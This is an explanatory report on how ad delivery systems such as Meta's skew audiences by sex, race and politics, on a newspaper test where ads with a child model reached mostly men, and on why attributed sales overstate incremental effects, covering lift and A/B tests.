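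The masculine pictures reached a more male audience than the feminine ones, whether or not people could see the pictures. When the target audience was everyone in the United States, the audiences reached were roughly 60% and 45% male. In smaller target audiences, the figures were about 43% and 39%. People saw the same white square in every invisible ad, so the difference must have come from Facebook's automatic analysis of the image files.

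The linked page can have a similar effect. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, tested this with political ads. Facebook's software visits the linked page when an advertiser creates an ad, so the researchers set up a website that recognised these visits. They made three identical-looking ads with an American flag and a call to register to vote. The site gave Facebook's software the contents of Donald Trump's campaign page for the first ad, Bernie Sanders's for the second, and a neutral page about voting for the third. Anyone else who followed the links went to the neutral page.

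The researchers targeted people whom Facebook had labelled as likely to engage with conservative or liberal political content. In the conservative audience, the ad that appeared to link to Sanders's page cost 1.5 times as much as the one that appeared to link to Trump's to reach the same number of people. In the liberal audience, the Trump version cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders version. The test was small, with a budget of $40 a day per ad for two days. However, viewers all saw the same thing, so their reactions cannot easily explain the result.

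Both these campaigns and the ones with invisible pictures asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, rather than to find people who would click. Predicted interest could still affect them because Facebook also used it to rate ads. Facebook wrote in its guidance at the time that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions, so more relevant ads often cost less". An advertiser who asks for reach therefore does not get a random sample of the target audience.

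### Faces in the picture

Many advertisers choose pictures of people to suggest whom a product or job is for. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, tested how the person in the picture affects who sees the ad. They bought 100 stock photographs of people, split equally by gender, race (Black or white) and five age groups from children to the elderly. They ran each photograph in the same Facebook ad for a career guide to project management, with clicks as the campaign objective. They drew the target audience from voter records in Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white voters in every age group.

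Photographs of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for photographs of white people. Photographs of older people tended to reach older users. Women made up 59.4% of the audience for photographs of children, but only about half for photographs of any other age group.

The audience for photographs of teenage girls was 56.6% male, although the ad was still for a career guide. Men aged 55 and over saw many more ads with pictures of younger women than ads with pictures of younger men. When the researchers repeated the test with people aged 45 or younger, pictures of women went more to women, so older men seem to account for part of the earlier result.

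Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and background, any of which might affect delivery. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change the apparent age, sex and race of five invented faces while keeping the rest of each picture nearly constant. The main patterns remained. The audience was 81% Black on average for ads with adult Black faces and 50% Black for ads with adult white faces. Pictures of young women again went disproportionately to men, even though this test excluded older users. The control was imperfect because changing a face from male to female also tended to broaden its smile.

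### Job, housing and election ads

The lumber and supermarket ads mentioned earlier came from a larger test of 11 occupations. Ali and colleagues made five ads for each occupation, each with a different picture: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or a scene without people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience.

Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it from where the ad was seen. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook's report on where people saw the ad then indicated the viewers' race.

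The lumber ads reached an audience that was more than 70% white and overwhelmingly male, while the ads for janitors reached an audience that was more than 75% Black and more than 65% female. Price differences between groups cannot explain this contrast because the ads ran side by side.

The researchers also advertised homes to rent and to buy. The audiences for these ads had little skew by sex, but their estimated white share ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. A neutral ad that linked to Google, which served as a baseline, reached about the same racial mix as the luxury rental ads, so the ads for cheap houses reached a whiter audience than this baseline.

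An employer could reach more Black applicants by changing the picture in a job ad, but probably not more women. Kaplan and colleagues added their generated faces to ads for the same 11 occupations. The audience for a lumber ad was 55% Black when the ad included a Black man's face and 28% Black when it included a white man's. Across all the jobs, replacing a white woman's face with a Black woman's raised the Black share of the audience by about 14 percentage points, and the equivalent change for men raised it by 7. The sex of the face had no significant effect on the proportion of women in the audience.

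In the election study, Ali and colleagues also ran ads that openly promoted each candidate to registered Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina. About 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 39% for the Trump ad and 47% for a neutral ad about voting. When the researchers targeted campaign donors instead, delivery of the three ads did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that Facebook may have known too little about the donors to predict their politics. That test also used half as many ads, so it was less likely to detect a difference.

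A candidate can still reach the other side's supporters by paying more. The researchers ran the ads for a week, showing each ad to a person at most once and spending up to $100 a day on each combination of ad and audience. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people in the conservative audience, and the Trump ad reached 7,588. By the end of the week, the totals were 17,964 and 21,792. The gap had shrunk from 37% to 18% as Facebook ran short of people who had not seen the ads. But in the liberal audience, the Trump ad still cost more than $40 per thousand people reached, compared with about $21 for the Sanders ad.

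### Similar jobs at different companies

An employer or platform might defend showing ads for lumber jobs mostly to men by arguing that more men are qualified for them. American law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. To test this defence, Imana and colleagues compared pairs of jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed.

One pair advertised jobs delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. About 98% of Domino's drivers were men, according to a report on its British stores, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per ad. They used neutral pictures and text, and asked both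 platforms to find likely applicants.

On Facebook, the ad for the company with more female workers reached a significantly more female audience in all nine comparisons. A difference in qualifications cannot easily explain why the Instacart ad reached more women than the Domino's ad, because someone qualified for one job was probably qualified for the other.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons had no significant difference, and the ninth barely passed the threshold. The researchers compared the female share of the two audiences, *f₁* and *f₂*, with a standard test:

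*Z* = (*f₁* − *f₂*) ÷ √[*f*(1 − *f*)(1 ÷ *n₁* + 1 ÷ *n₂*)]

Here *f* is the female share of both audiences combined, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two audiences. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. In one of the LinkedIn runs, women received 233 of 474 impressions of the Domino's ad (49%) and 232 of 426 impressions of the Instacart ad (54%). The value is about 1.6, so the five-point gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real skew too small for this sample to confirm. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, and inferring it from their county left out 31% to 44% of impressions in this set of runs.

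The researchers also repeated the Facebook ads with reach as the objective. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons. Asking for applicants therefore seems to have increased the skew but not to have been its only cause.

### Whether the skew reflects real interest

Men and women who are equally qualified for two jobs may still differ in which one they prefer. More women might prefer Instacart's hours, for example, and Facebook might have learned this from their past behaviour. The company comparisons do not rule that out.

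Skew that follows people's tastes can be useful. Ali and colleagues advertised three lists of the year's best albums to the same target audience. The people shown the ads were 45% white for a general list, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. Ali and colleagues accept that the system may be working as intended if musical tastes differ in this way.

The results with invisible pictures and disguised links are consistent with this explanation. They show that Facebook's automated analysis of an ad's content affects delivery independently of how viewers react to the ad. But the software may have learned to associate barbells with men from accurate records of who clicked on earlier ads. Its prediction was presumably wrong for an ad that looked like a white square, but only because the researchers had hidden from people a picture that the software could still detect.

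As in the STEM test, the click rates of people who saw the ads cannot show whether the predictions were accurate, because Facebook had selected those people. A better test would show each ad to random samples of men and women and compare their responses with the predictions. Random delivery within the target audience, which Ali and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy for some ads, would also provide this evidence.

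Even when predictions are accurate, the skew in delivery can be much larger than the difference in interest, because buying the cheapest predicted clicks first can give nearly all of a small campaign's impressions to a group with only a modest advantage. A 90% male audience for lumber jobs therefore does not mean men are nine times as likely to be interested. In related work cited by Corpus and Koenecke, Baumann and colleagues found that when groups respond at different rates, equalising delivery reduces the total response even if the predictions are perfect. An employer who wants a balanced pool of applicants may have to accept fewer clicks.

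More recent evidence is mixed. The state agency's Google campaign for clicks leaned towards men, who also clicked more often, and this fits the real-interest explanation. In the campaign that maximised further clicks within the website, women were slightly more likely to respond, but Corpus and Koenecke found no consistent lean towards them. These were search ads, so the people who saw them had already shown some interest by searching for business terms.

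Imana and colleagues reported in 2025 that real ads on Meta for housing and other opportunities reached audiences closer in make-up to the eligible audience when Meta applied its correction for skew than when it did not. Meta's ordinary delivery was therefore still producing some skew years after the first experiments. The comparison does not separate the effect of predicted interest from the effect of price.

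Real interest in an ad may also have little to do with the product. If an older man clicks on an ad for a career guide because it pictures a young woman, a platform that predicted his click was correct. Kaplan and colleagues point out that such delivery may go against the advertiser's intention even if it accurately reflects what older men like. They cite press reports that when Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, advertised in the United States with pictures of young women, Facebook showed the ads disproportionately to middle-aged men.

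## Ads for children's products that were shown mostly to men

The children's jewellery maker whose Instagram ads went almost entirely to adult men learned this from the automated report on her campaign. Worried, she contacted *The New York Times*, which had reported in February 2024 on men who sexualise young girls featured on Instagram accounts run by their parents. Two of the paper's reporters, Keller and Valentino-DeVries, ran their own campaign with her photographs to test whether it would reach a similar audience, and published the results in May 2024.

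### The test

The reporters opened two new Instagram accounts and paid to promote posts from them. Some posts showed the jewellery maker's model, a five-year-old girl, in a tank top and a sparkly charm, her face turned away from the camera. Others showed the clothing and jewellery without her, or with a black box covering her. None of the ads had text. The reporters aimed them all at people interested in topics such as childhood, dance and cheerleading. On average, women made up an estimated 68% of these groups, according to Meta's audience tool.

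In one group of tests, the reporters compared the ads that showed the girl with those that showed only the products:

| | Men | Women | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target audience, by Meta's estimate | 32% | 68% | 0.5 |
| Audience for ads showing only the products | 64% | 33% | 1.9 |
| Audience for ads showing the child | 95% | 4% | 24 |

Across the tests, about 80% of the audience was male on average. The figures for the ads come from Instagram's account statistics, and some do not add up to 100% because of rounding and missing data.

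The ratio of men to women is a better guide to the two steps in the table than the male share, because a share cannot go above 100%. The ratio for the product ads was about four times that of the target audience. With the child in the picture, the ratio was about twelve times that of the product ads, although the male share rose by about the same amount in each step (32 and then 31 percentage points).

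### Who responded

Dozens of Instagram users responded directly to the ads, some with sexual messages. Keller and Valentino-DeVries matched names and pictures on the accounts with public records and identified four convicted sex offenders among those who sent messages, left comments or liked the photographs. Five other men had arrest records involving crimes against children. Some of the men who responded said they did so out of concern for the girl.

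About three dozen of the men also followed parent-run accounts of child influencers that the newspaper had studied earlier, and nearly 100 followed accounts that featured or advertised adult pornography. A platform can use records of which accounts people follow to predict who will respond to a picture, but these figures do not prove that Meta's software did so here.

Instagram bans convicted sex offenders from holding accounts. The reporters flagged the men through Meta's reporting tool, but the accounts stayed online for about a week, until the reporters raised them with a company spokesman. One of the men was subject to a New York law that requires sex offenders to register their email addresses, which the state passes to Meta and other technology companies every week. Meta did not explain how he was able to open an account.

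### Competition, image matching and ad quality

Piotr Sapiezynski, a Northeastern University researcher who worked on several of the earlier Facebook experiments, told the reporters that advertisers compete to reach women because women account for most consumer spending in the United States. This competition raises the price of showing ads to women. He said the software therefore probably turned to men who were easier to reach and whose past interactions with similar content suggested they would engage.

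Dean Eckles, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former Facebook data scientist, said Meta's image tools help predict who will be interested in a new picture by matching it to users who have shown interest in similar ones. He also pointed to similarities between the ad system and the software that recommends posts. In 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* set up test accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other children, and Instagram recommended sexualised photographs of children and adults to those accounts.

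Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, called the test a "manufactured experience" that ignored many of the factors that determine who sees an ad, and said the data were too limited to support conclusions. The company agreed that advertisers compete for women's attention. But it said the ads had gone to men partly because they were of low quality, since they came from new accounts and had pictures without any explanation. It also said that its audience tool estimates who is eligible to see an ad and does not promise a particular audience.

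Low ad quality and the higher price of reaching women could together help explain why the audience for the product ads was 64% male. A poorly rated ad wins fewer of the expensive auctions, so if women cost more to reach, it reaches fewer of them.

Neither explanation readily accounts for why adding the child raised the male share to 95%. As Sapiezynski noted, the ads without the child should have had the same low quality. Meta's rating also covers the picture, so the photographs of the girl could have scored worse than the product photographs, but Meta did not say that they had. Of the three explanations, only image matching directly predicts a difference between the ads with and without the child.

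Meta's remark about its audience tool is correct but doesn't explain the result. The tool describes the target audience, and the merchant complained that the actual audience was nothing like it.

### What the comparison isolates

The ads with and without the child had the same targeting and came from the same new accounts, so the comparison suggests that her image added to the skew, whatever caused the rest. The comparison also does not depend on Meta's estimate of the target audience, which is only a rough baseline because the people who open Instagram on a given day may differ from the eligible audience as a whole.

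The evidence would be stronger if the article gave the budgets, the campaign objective and when each version ran. If the versions ran at different times or on different budgets, prices could explain part of the gap. If the objective was to get likes or messages, the delivery system would favour people who respond to pictures of children over people who buy jewellery.

The test also doesn't show why the product ads reached mostly men. Showing ads to women may have cost more, or the ads may have been of poor quality. Image matching could also have contributed, because software might associate a small girl's tank top with earlier pictures of girls wearing similar clothes. An ad for an unrelated product, run from the same accounts to the same target audience, would have helped distinguish between these explanations. The version with the black box might also have helped, but the article gives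 no separate result for it.

Keller and Valentino-DeVries do not report how many ads they ran or how many people saw them, but chance differences between individual viewers are probably not the main worry. If 50 people had seen each version, a gap between 64% and 95% would give a value of about 3.8 on the standard test for comparing two shares, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. Nearly 100 of the men who interacted with the ads followed pornography accounts, so the total number of viewers must have been larger.

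A bigger limitation is that the test used photographs of only one girl in one outfit. Another child, pose or product might have led to a different result, and the reporters did not test pictures of boys. In the Facebook experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, photographs of children reached more women than men, and older women saw more of them, so ads that show children do not always go mostly to men. The difference could come from the girl's clothing, the choice of dance and cheerleading as interests, the lack of text or changes in Meta's software between the two studies.

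A 95% male audience is also weak evidence about men in general, because a small campaign reaches only a tiny part of a large target audience. A few thousand men with a long record of liking pictures of young girls could use up the budget. Targeting people interested in dance or cheerleading might not exclude these men, since the software may classify a man who follows many young dancers as interested in dance.

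### What other shops saw

Three other businesses described similar problems with their own ads, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of the test's unusual set-up. Their accounts are not controlled comparisons and cannot show how common the problem is.

- Bella & Omi, a children's clothing business in West Virginia, received sexualised comments from men when it began advertising on Facebook in 2021. One of its founders, Morgan Koontz, said the comments had made the models and the owners uncomfortable. When the business expanded to Instagram, the owners targeted only women, although fathers and grandfathers were among their regular customers.
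- Tightspot Dancewear Center, in Pennsylvania, also restricts its ads to women. Its owner, Lindsey Rowse, said that when she did not exclude men, they made up as much as 75% of her audience and few of them bought anything. She also limits how often she shares photographs of child models in ordinary posts, because these often attract men too.
- Young Days, a children's clothing company in Utah, saw the male share of its ads' reach more than double in the first months of 2024, with no major change in its targeting. Brian Bergman, who oversees its online sales, said the shift had hurt sales. The company has since concentrated on reaching women.

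The change at Young Days suggests that an advertiser can develop this problem without doing anything new. Rival bids, Meta's predictions or the company's own pictures may have changed, but Bergman's account does not give enough detail to tell which of these changed.

Restricting ads to women excludes the men who respond for sexual reasons, but also the fathers and grandfathers whom Bella & Omi would like to reach. A shop could instead leave children out of its pictures, but parents may want to see how the clothes look on a child, and in the newspaper's test the ads without the child still went mostly to men.

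A newer feature might ease the trade-off. *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta will let outside advertising tools set different age ranges and genders for different elements of one campaign. If these settings work as firm limits, a shop could show pictures of child models only to women and pictures of the clothes alone to everyone.

### A loss for the shop and a danger to the child

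A shop wastes money when its ads reach the wrong audience. Men can be cheaper to reach, so the share of spending wasted may be smaller than the share of impressions shown to them. Suppose that 1,000 impressions cost $8 for men and $20 for women, as in the earlier dancewear example. If 75% of a shop's impressions go to men, they account for about 55% of its spending. If the men buy nothing, each sale still costs more than twice as much as it would if the shop spent all the money on reaching women.

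The results can look good while this is happening, because a like from a man with a sexual interest in the model counts the same as a like from a grandmother choosing a present. If the software then uses that like to decide who sees the next ad, the shop's spending helps the software find more such men. Engagement has the same weakness as a proxy for sales in other campaigns, but here the people the ads attract can harm the child in the picture.

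An ad also shows a photograph of a child to men who might never have looked for the shop, and lets them comment on it or write to the account that posted it. In the test, the first message from a man with a relevant arrest record came within hours, along with a phone call.

Checking the content of ads would not catch this problem, because a picture of a girl wearing a necklace doesn't break any rules. Former Meta employees told Keller and Valentino-DeVries that safety teams looked for harmful ads, such as ads for scams or illegal drugs, and found it harder to spot harmless ads that reached dangerous audiences. To spot those ads, a platform has to examine who sees an ad as well as what is in it.

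### Later responses from Meta and the courts

As of late 2026, neither Meta nor any court or regulator appears to have announced a measure aimed specifically at lawful ads for children's products that reach the wrong adults, though several have dealt with related problems.

The most closely related change is one Meta announced in July 2025 for accounts run by adults that mainly feature children. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) says Instagram would avoid recommending these accounts to "potentially suspicious adults", such as people teenagers have blocked. It would also make the accounts harder for such adults to find in search, hide these adults' comments and apply its strictest message settings. Meta said it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts earlier that year for leaving sexualised comments on, or requesting sexual images from, accounts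 featuring children under 13.

The announcement covers recommendations, search, comments and messages, but does not mention ads. It shows that Meta can identify some suspicious adults. Keeping ads with child models away from those people would be a much narrower restriction than excluding all men, and would still let Bella & Omi reach grandfathers. It would miss anyone the system had not yet identified.

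In a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, a judge concluded in August 2026 that Instagram and Facebook recommend children's accounts to adult sexual predators when the software predicts engagement (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The judge cited an internal Meta document from June 2019, which reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers. This evidence about the recommendation system is stronger than what the newspaper had, but it supports Eckles's explanation of the ads only indirectly.

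The judge ordered Meta not to recommend the accounts of people under 18 to adults who have no connection to them. This may not protect children who appear in ads from a shop's account. He declined to block specific advertising and refused the state's requests to change the algorithms. He found those requests vague and likely to conflict with constitutional protection of speech and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. The order covers only New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

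Later that month, Meta reached a settlement worth about $18 billion with 48 states. *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026) describes terms that mostly concern young people's own use of the apps, such as a two-hour daily limit and better age checks. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, objected that the deal left on by default the recommendation algorithms that connect children with predators.

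In an August letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Mark Warner (2026) complained that the company's own review had approved ads that promoted child abuse material. Better review could stop those ads because their content is illegal, but the jewellery maker's photographs would still pass review.

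## Why recorded sales can differ from sales the ad caused

In the earlier example, the dancewear shop's campaign reached only men because men's clicks were cheap. Asking the platform to optimise for sales instead of clicks would have fixed that, but a platform cannot observe which sales an ad caused. It counts the sales that came after an ad, including sales to people who would have bought anyway.

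### How platforms credit a sale to an ad

Attribution means crediting a sale, or another counted action, to an ad. The platform usually learns of a sale from code on the shop's website or in its app. It then checks whether the buyer saw or clicked one of the shop's ads within a set period before the sale, called the attribution window. Under a seven-day last-click rule, the credit goes to the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within the seven days before the sale. Other rules also credit ads that the buyer saw but didn't click.

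These rules depend on order and timing, not on what the buyer would have done without the ad. Suppose a parent buys leotards from the dancewear shop every September. This year she sees the shop's ad and clicks it because that is quicker than typing the address. The platform credits the ad with a sale the shop would have made anyway.

Attribution can also miss sales. Another parent might scroll past the ad, then remember the shop three weeks later and buy something. The ad caused that sale, but a seven-day click rule gives it no credit. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) notes that last-click counts can be too high or too low for these reasons.

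The incremental effect of an ad is the number of sales that would not have happened without it. For one person, it is

incremental effect = *p₁* − *p₀*

where *p₁* is the chance that the person buys if shown the ad and *p₀* is the chance that they buy if not shown it. The platform has plenty of data on people who saw the ad, so it can estimate *p₁*. It can never observe the same person both with and without the ad, which makes the difference much harder to estimate.

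### Why the software favours people who would buy anyway

Suppose a shop can spend $100 to advertise to either 1,000 past customers or 1,000 new prospects. The platform credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Past customers | New prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers if they see the ad | 100 | 20 |
| Buyers if they do not | 95 | 5 |
| Sales the platform records | 100 | 20 |
| Sales the ad causes | 5 | 15 |
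| Cost of a recorded sale | $1 | $5 |
| Cost of a caused sale | $20 | $6.67 |

Software that seeks the lowest cost per recorded sale will choose the past customers, although the ad causes three times as many sales among the new prospects. If the shop earns $10 on each sale before paying for ads, it loses $50 by advertising to past customers, because the ad brings in only five extra sales. Counting all recorded sales makes this loss look like a $900 profit. Advertising to the new prospects would have made the shop $50.

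More accurate predictions of who will buy would not solve this problem. The platform could correctly predict that 10% of past customers and 2% of new prospects will buy after seeing the ad, and still choose past customers when the ad would cause more sales among new prospects.

Because the software counts recorded sales, it switches to new prospects only if they cost less than a fifth as much to reach as past customers. If it counted the sales the ads caused, it would choose new prospects until they cost three times as much. At any relative price between those limits, the software spends the money on past customers when it would cause more sales among new prospects.

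The bias depends on how the ad affects purchases. If it tripled purchases in both groups, the group with more recorded sales would also have more caused sales, and the software would choose correctly. The software chooses wrongly when the ad hardly affects the decisions of the people most likely to buy. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a continuing problem in systems that choose people by their predicted response, including in marketing.

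A company that buys advertising space on an advertiser's behalf may lose money by choosing the people whose chance of buying the ad raises most. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, give an example in which the advertiser pays the company $100 for each credited sale. One person has a 4% chance of buying with the ad and a 3% chance without it. Another has a 2% chance with the ad and a 0.1% chance without it. Rival bidders offer $3.50 to reach either person.

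The usual method is to bid the chance of a sale times the payment, which gives bids of $4 for the first person and $2 for the second. The company therefore wins the first person for $3.50 and expects to earn $4. Showing the ad to the second person would raise the chance of a sale by almost twice as much (1.9 percentage points instead of 1), but the company would pay $3.50 for that impression and expect to earn $2.

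Meta often charges for impressions, so it would not lose money in quite this way. It may still have a similar incentive, because advertisers who judge platforms by recorded sales are likely to move their budgets when those sales fall.

Xu and colleagues tested several bidding methods on Yahoo's system with five advertisers. In the campaign data they examined, fewer than 10% of sales and other counted actions came from people who had recently seen the advertiser's ad through Yahoo, so most customers acted without its help. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) reports that one method in the test, which based bids on the ad's predicted incremental effect, brought in more sales, while the ordinary method received more of the credit.

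### How a lift test works

A lift test measures the incremental effect by withholding the ad from a random group of people. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe Meta's version:

1. Meta randomly assigns the people in the target audience to a test group, who may see the ad, or a control group, who may not.
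2. The auctions run in the same way for both groups. If the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, the software removes it and shows the next-best ad instead.
3. Meta counts the purchases in both groups, including those that its attribution rules would not credit to any ad.
4. It compares the number of purchases per person in the two groups.

The comparison includes people in the test group who never saw the ad. Leaving them out would bias the result, because people who see an ad tend to be more active online and may be more likely to buy even without the ad.

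Researchers once tried to solve this problem by showing the control group an unrelated charity ad. Braun and Schwartz point out that the platform also chooses who sees the charity ad, so the two groups can still differ. When they ran two charity ads in a Facebook test in Detroit, one audience was 57.0% female and the other was 50.8% female.

In a hypothetical lift test, 9,900 of the 900,000 people in the test group buy (1.1%), as do 1,000 of the 100,000 people in the control group (1%). The difference is 0.1 percentage points, so the ad caused about 900 of the 9,900 purchases in the test group. If three-quarters of the test group saw the ad, the ad raised those people's chance of buying by about 0.13 percentage points on average (0.1 ÷ 0.75).

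Even with a million people, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 310 to 1,490 extra purchases. With a tenth as many people and the same purchase rates, the shop could not rule out that the ad had no effect. Gordon and colleagues note that ads usually have small effects, which take large samples to detect. A small shop may therefore be unable to measure the incremental effect of its ads, even if the platform offers the test for free.

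Withholding the ad also loses the advertiser and the platform some sales, so advertisers are reluctant to test every campaign. Even so, industry guidelines published in 2024 for ads sold by retailers strongly recommended randomised tests, according to *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025).

### How far recorded sales overstate the effect

The best-known experiments come from eBay, which spent heavily on search ads in 2012. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes how the company stopped advertising on searches that included the word "eBay" on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, but continued on Google for comparison. Clicks on eBay's free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost ad clicks.

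eBay also switched off its ads on other searches, such as those for a type of product, in some regions of the United States. The ads turned out to have increased purchases by new and infrequent customers. But most of the money had gone on frequent customers, whose purchases did not depend on the ads, so eBay lost money on the ads overall. This closely resembles the example of past customers and new prospects.

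eBay was an unusual advertiser because nearly everyone knew of it and its free results already ranked highly. A little-known shop might lose many more customers by switching off its search ads.

TikTok, also a well-known company, had a similar problem when it advertised for new users. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to ads with the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. They ran 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets and published individual results for eight cases, in which the credited number exceeded the measured one by 179% to 334%. The ads had therefore brought in only about 23% to 36% of the credited users in these cases.

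TikTok's researchers also adjusted for people who would have joined a little later without the ad. An ad that only brings sign-ups forward can look effective in a short experiment, because the control group has not yet had time to join.

On Meta's platforms, the overstatement was smaller on average. Gordon and colleagues examined 998 large lift tests that American advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The median test included 7.4 million people and lasted 28 days. The tests gave 2,226 results in total because many measured several actions, such as page visits, additions to a shopping basket and purchases.

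The seven-day last-click count was 1.33 times the incremental effect on average. The ratio was 1.2 for online shops, 1.5 for other retailers and 2.0 for travel companies. In the first section's hypothetical shop, 20 of the 50 credited buyers would have ordered anyway. That is a ratio of 1.67, so the example is plausible.

Last-click counts were much better for ranking campaigns than for measuring their effects. Campaigns with more credited actions per dollar usually also had more incremental actions per dollar, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). But an advertiser who used last-click counts to decide whether each campaign beat a set target would have reached a different conclusion from the lift test in 12% to 20% of cases.

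Gordon and colleagues suggest that clicks may be more informative on social media than on search engines. Someone who searches for a product may already intend to buy it, and the ad is just the first link on the page. Someone scrolling through pictures of friends is less likely to have planned a purchase, so a click followed by a sale is better evidence that the ad caused the sale. This might partly explain why the overstatement was smaller at Meta than at eBay, though the advertisers also differed.

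The Meta figures come only from large tests that advertisers chose to run, and they predate Apple's 2021 restrictions on tracking people across apps, which reduced what Meta could record. They cover only last-click attribution. Rules that credit an ad when someone merely saw it would count more sales, including many that the ad did not cause. Moakler works for Meta, and the other two authors once worked part-time for Facebook.

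### How an A/B test can pick the wrong ad

Advertisers can compare two ads with a Meta A/B test, which randomly divides people into two groups and makes each group eligible to see only one of the ads. Meta's usual delivery system then chooses who in each group sees the ad. The test has no group without ads, and Meta counts only the actions it credits to each ad. The winner is the ad most likely to have the lower cost per credited action.

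An A/B test can therefore favour the ad that causes fewer sales. Suppose the shop in the earlier example tests the ad "Time for a new pair?" against "Starting dance classes?". If the platform shows the first ad to past customers and the second to new prospects, it will record 100 sales for the first and 20 for the second, so the first will win. Lift tests would show that the first ad caused 5 sales and the second 15.

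Divergent delivery can also mislead an advertiser who cares only about clicks. Braun and Schwartz's landscaper wants to know whether to present her gardens as sustainable or decorative. In an invented version of her test, nature lovers make up 20% of her target audience and home decorators the other 80%. Both groups cost the same to reach, and the platform shows each ad only to the group that responds to it best:

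| | Click rate among nature lovers | Click rate among home decorators | Click rate in a random sample of the target audience | Click rate in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability ad | 4% | 1% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Decorative ad | 1% | 2% | 1.8% | 2% |

The sustainability ad wins the test easily, and the landscaper should use it if she advertises on the platform with a small budget. But the decorative version would work slightly better on a billboard or in a brochure, where no software picks the readers. The same may be true on the platform if her budget grows enough to reach the whole target audience.

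Braun and Schwartz encountered this problem in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test recruitment ads on Facebook. The city wanted to learn which messages appealed to possible applicants so it could also use them on posters and at job fairs. The researchers tested 12 job ads and the two charity ads, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of the audience for ads about patrol officers.

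These differences are modest, but Braun and Schwartz argue that the traits hidden from advertisers probably differ more. Adjusting the results for gender would therefore not make the comparison fair.

The Detroit test also had a control group for each ad, so it could measure how much each ad increased applications among the people it reached. Such a test can show which ad causes more sales when the platform chooses the audience, but not whether an ad did better because of its message or because of the people who saw it.

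### Meta's data on its own tests

Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to measure how common the problem is. Three of the five authors are regular employees of Meta who own its shares, and Burtch works there part-time. Their jobs gave them access to data that outside researchers cannot get, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

They compared the groups in each test on 86 traits. Fourteen were ordinary facts, such as sex, age band, language and number of friends. The other 72 were the numbers in a list that Meta's ad software uses to summarise a person's behaviour. For each trait, the researchers calculated the standardised difference between the groups:

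standardised difference = (average in group 1 − average in group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. The researchers treated a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations as meaningful. For the share of women in an audience, that is a gap of about 10 percentage points, such as 55% versus 45%. The gap between the Detroit police ads was about half that size, so it would not have counted as meaningful.

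In tests from spring 2025, only 0.16% of the standardised differences between groups exceeded 0.2 in 3,204 lift tests, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests. Random assignment was therefore working as it should in the lift tests, while the ads in an A/B test often reached noticeably different people.

The contrast somewhat overstates the effect of divergent delivery. Many of the A/B tests compared campaigns with different target audiences, budgets or objectives, so advertisers caused some of the differences. The A/B tests were also smaller on average. The study included tests with as few as 30 sampled impressions per ad, and at that size more than two-fifths of the differences would exceed 0.2 by chance alone. But chance cannot explain the whole pattern, because a quarter of the differences in the A/B tests were statistically significant, when only 5% would be expected if the audiences were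 alike.

The data also support Braun and Schwartz's suspicion about hidden traits. In the A/B tests, 24% of the differences in the behavioural summaries exceeded 0.2, compared with 14% of the differences in ordinary traits.

### Whether divergent delivery is a flaw

Burtch and colleagues do not dispute that divergent delivery happens, but they argue that it is intentional and useful. An advertiser who runs the winning ad after the test will use the same delivery system, so a test that includes the system's choices shows how the campaign is likely to perform. A test that forced both ads to reach the same people would matter mainly to academics and to advertisers looking for broader lessons about their messages.

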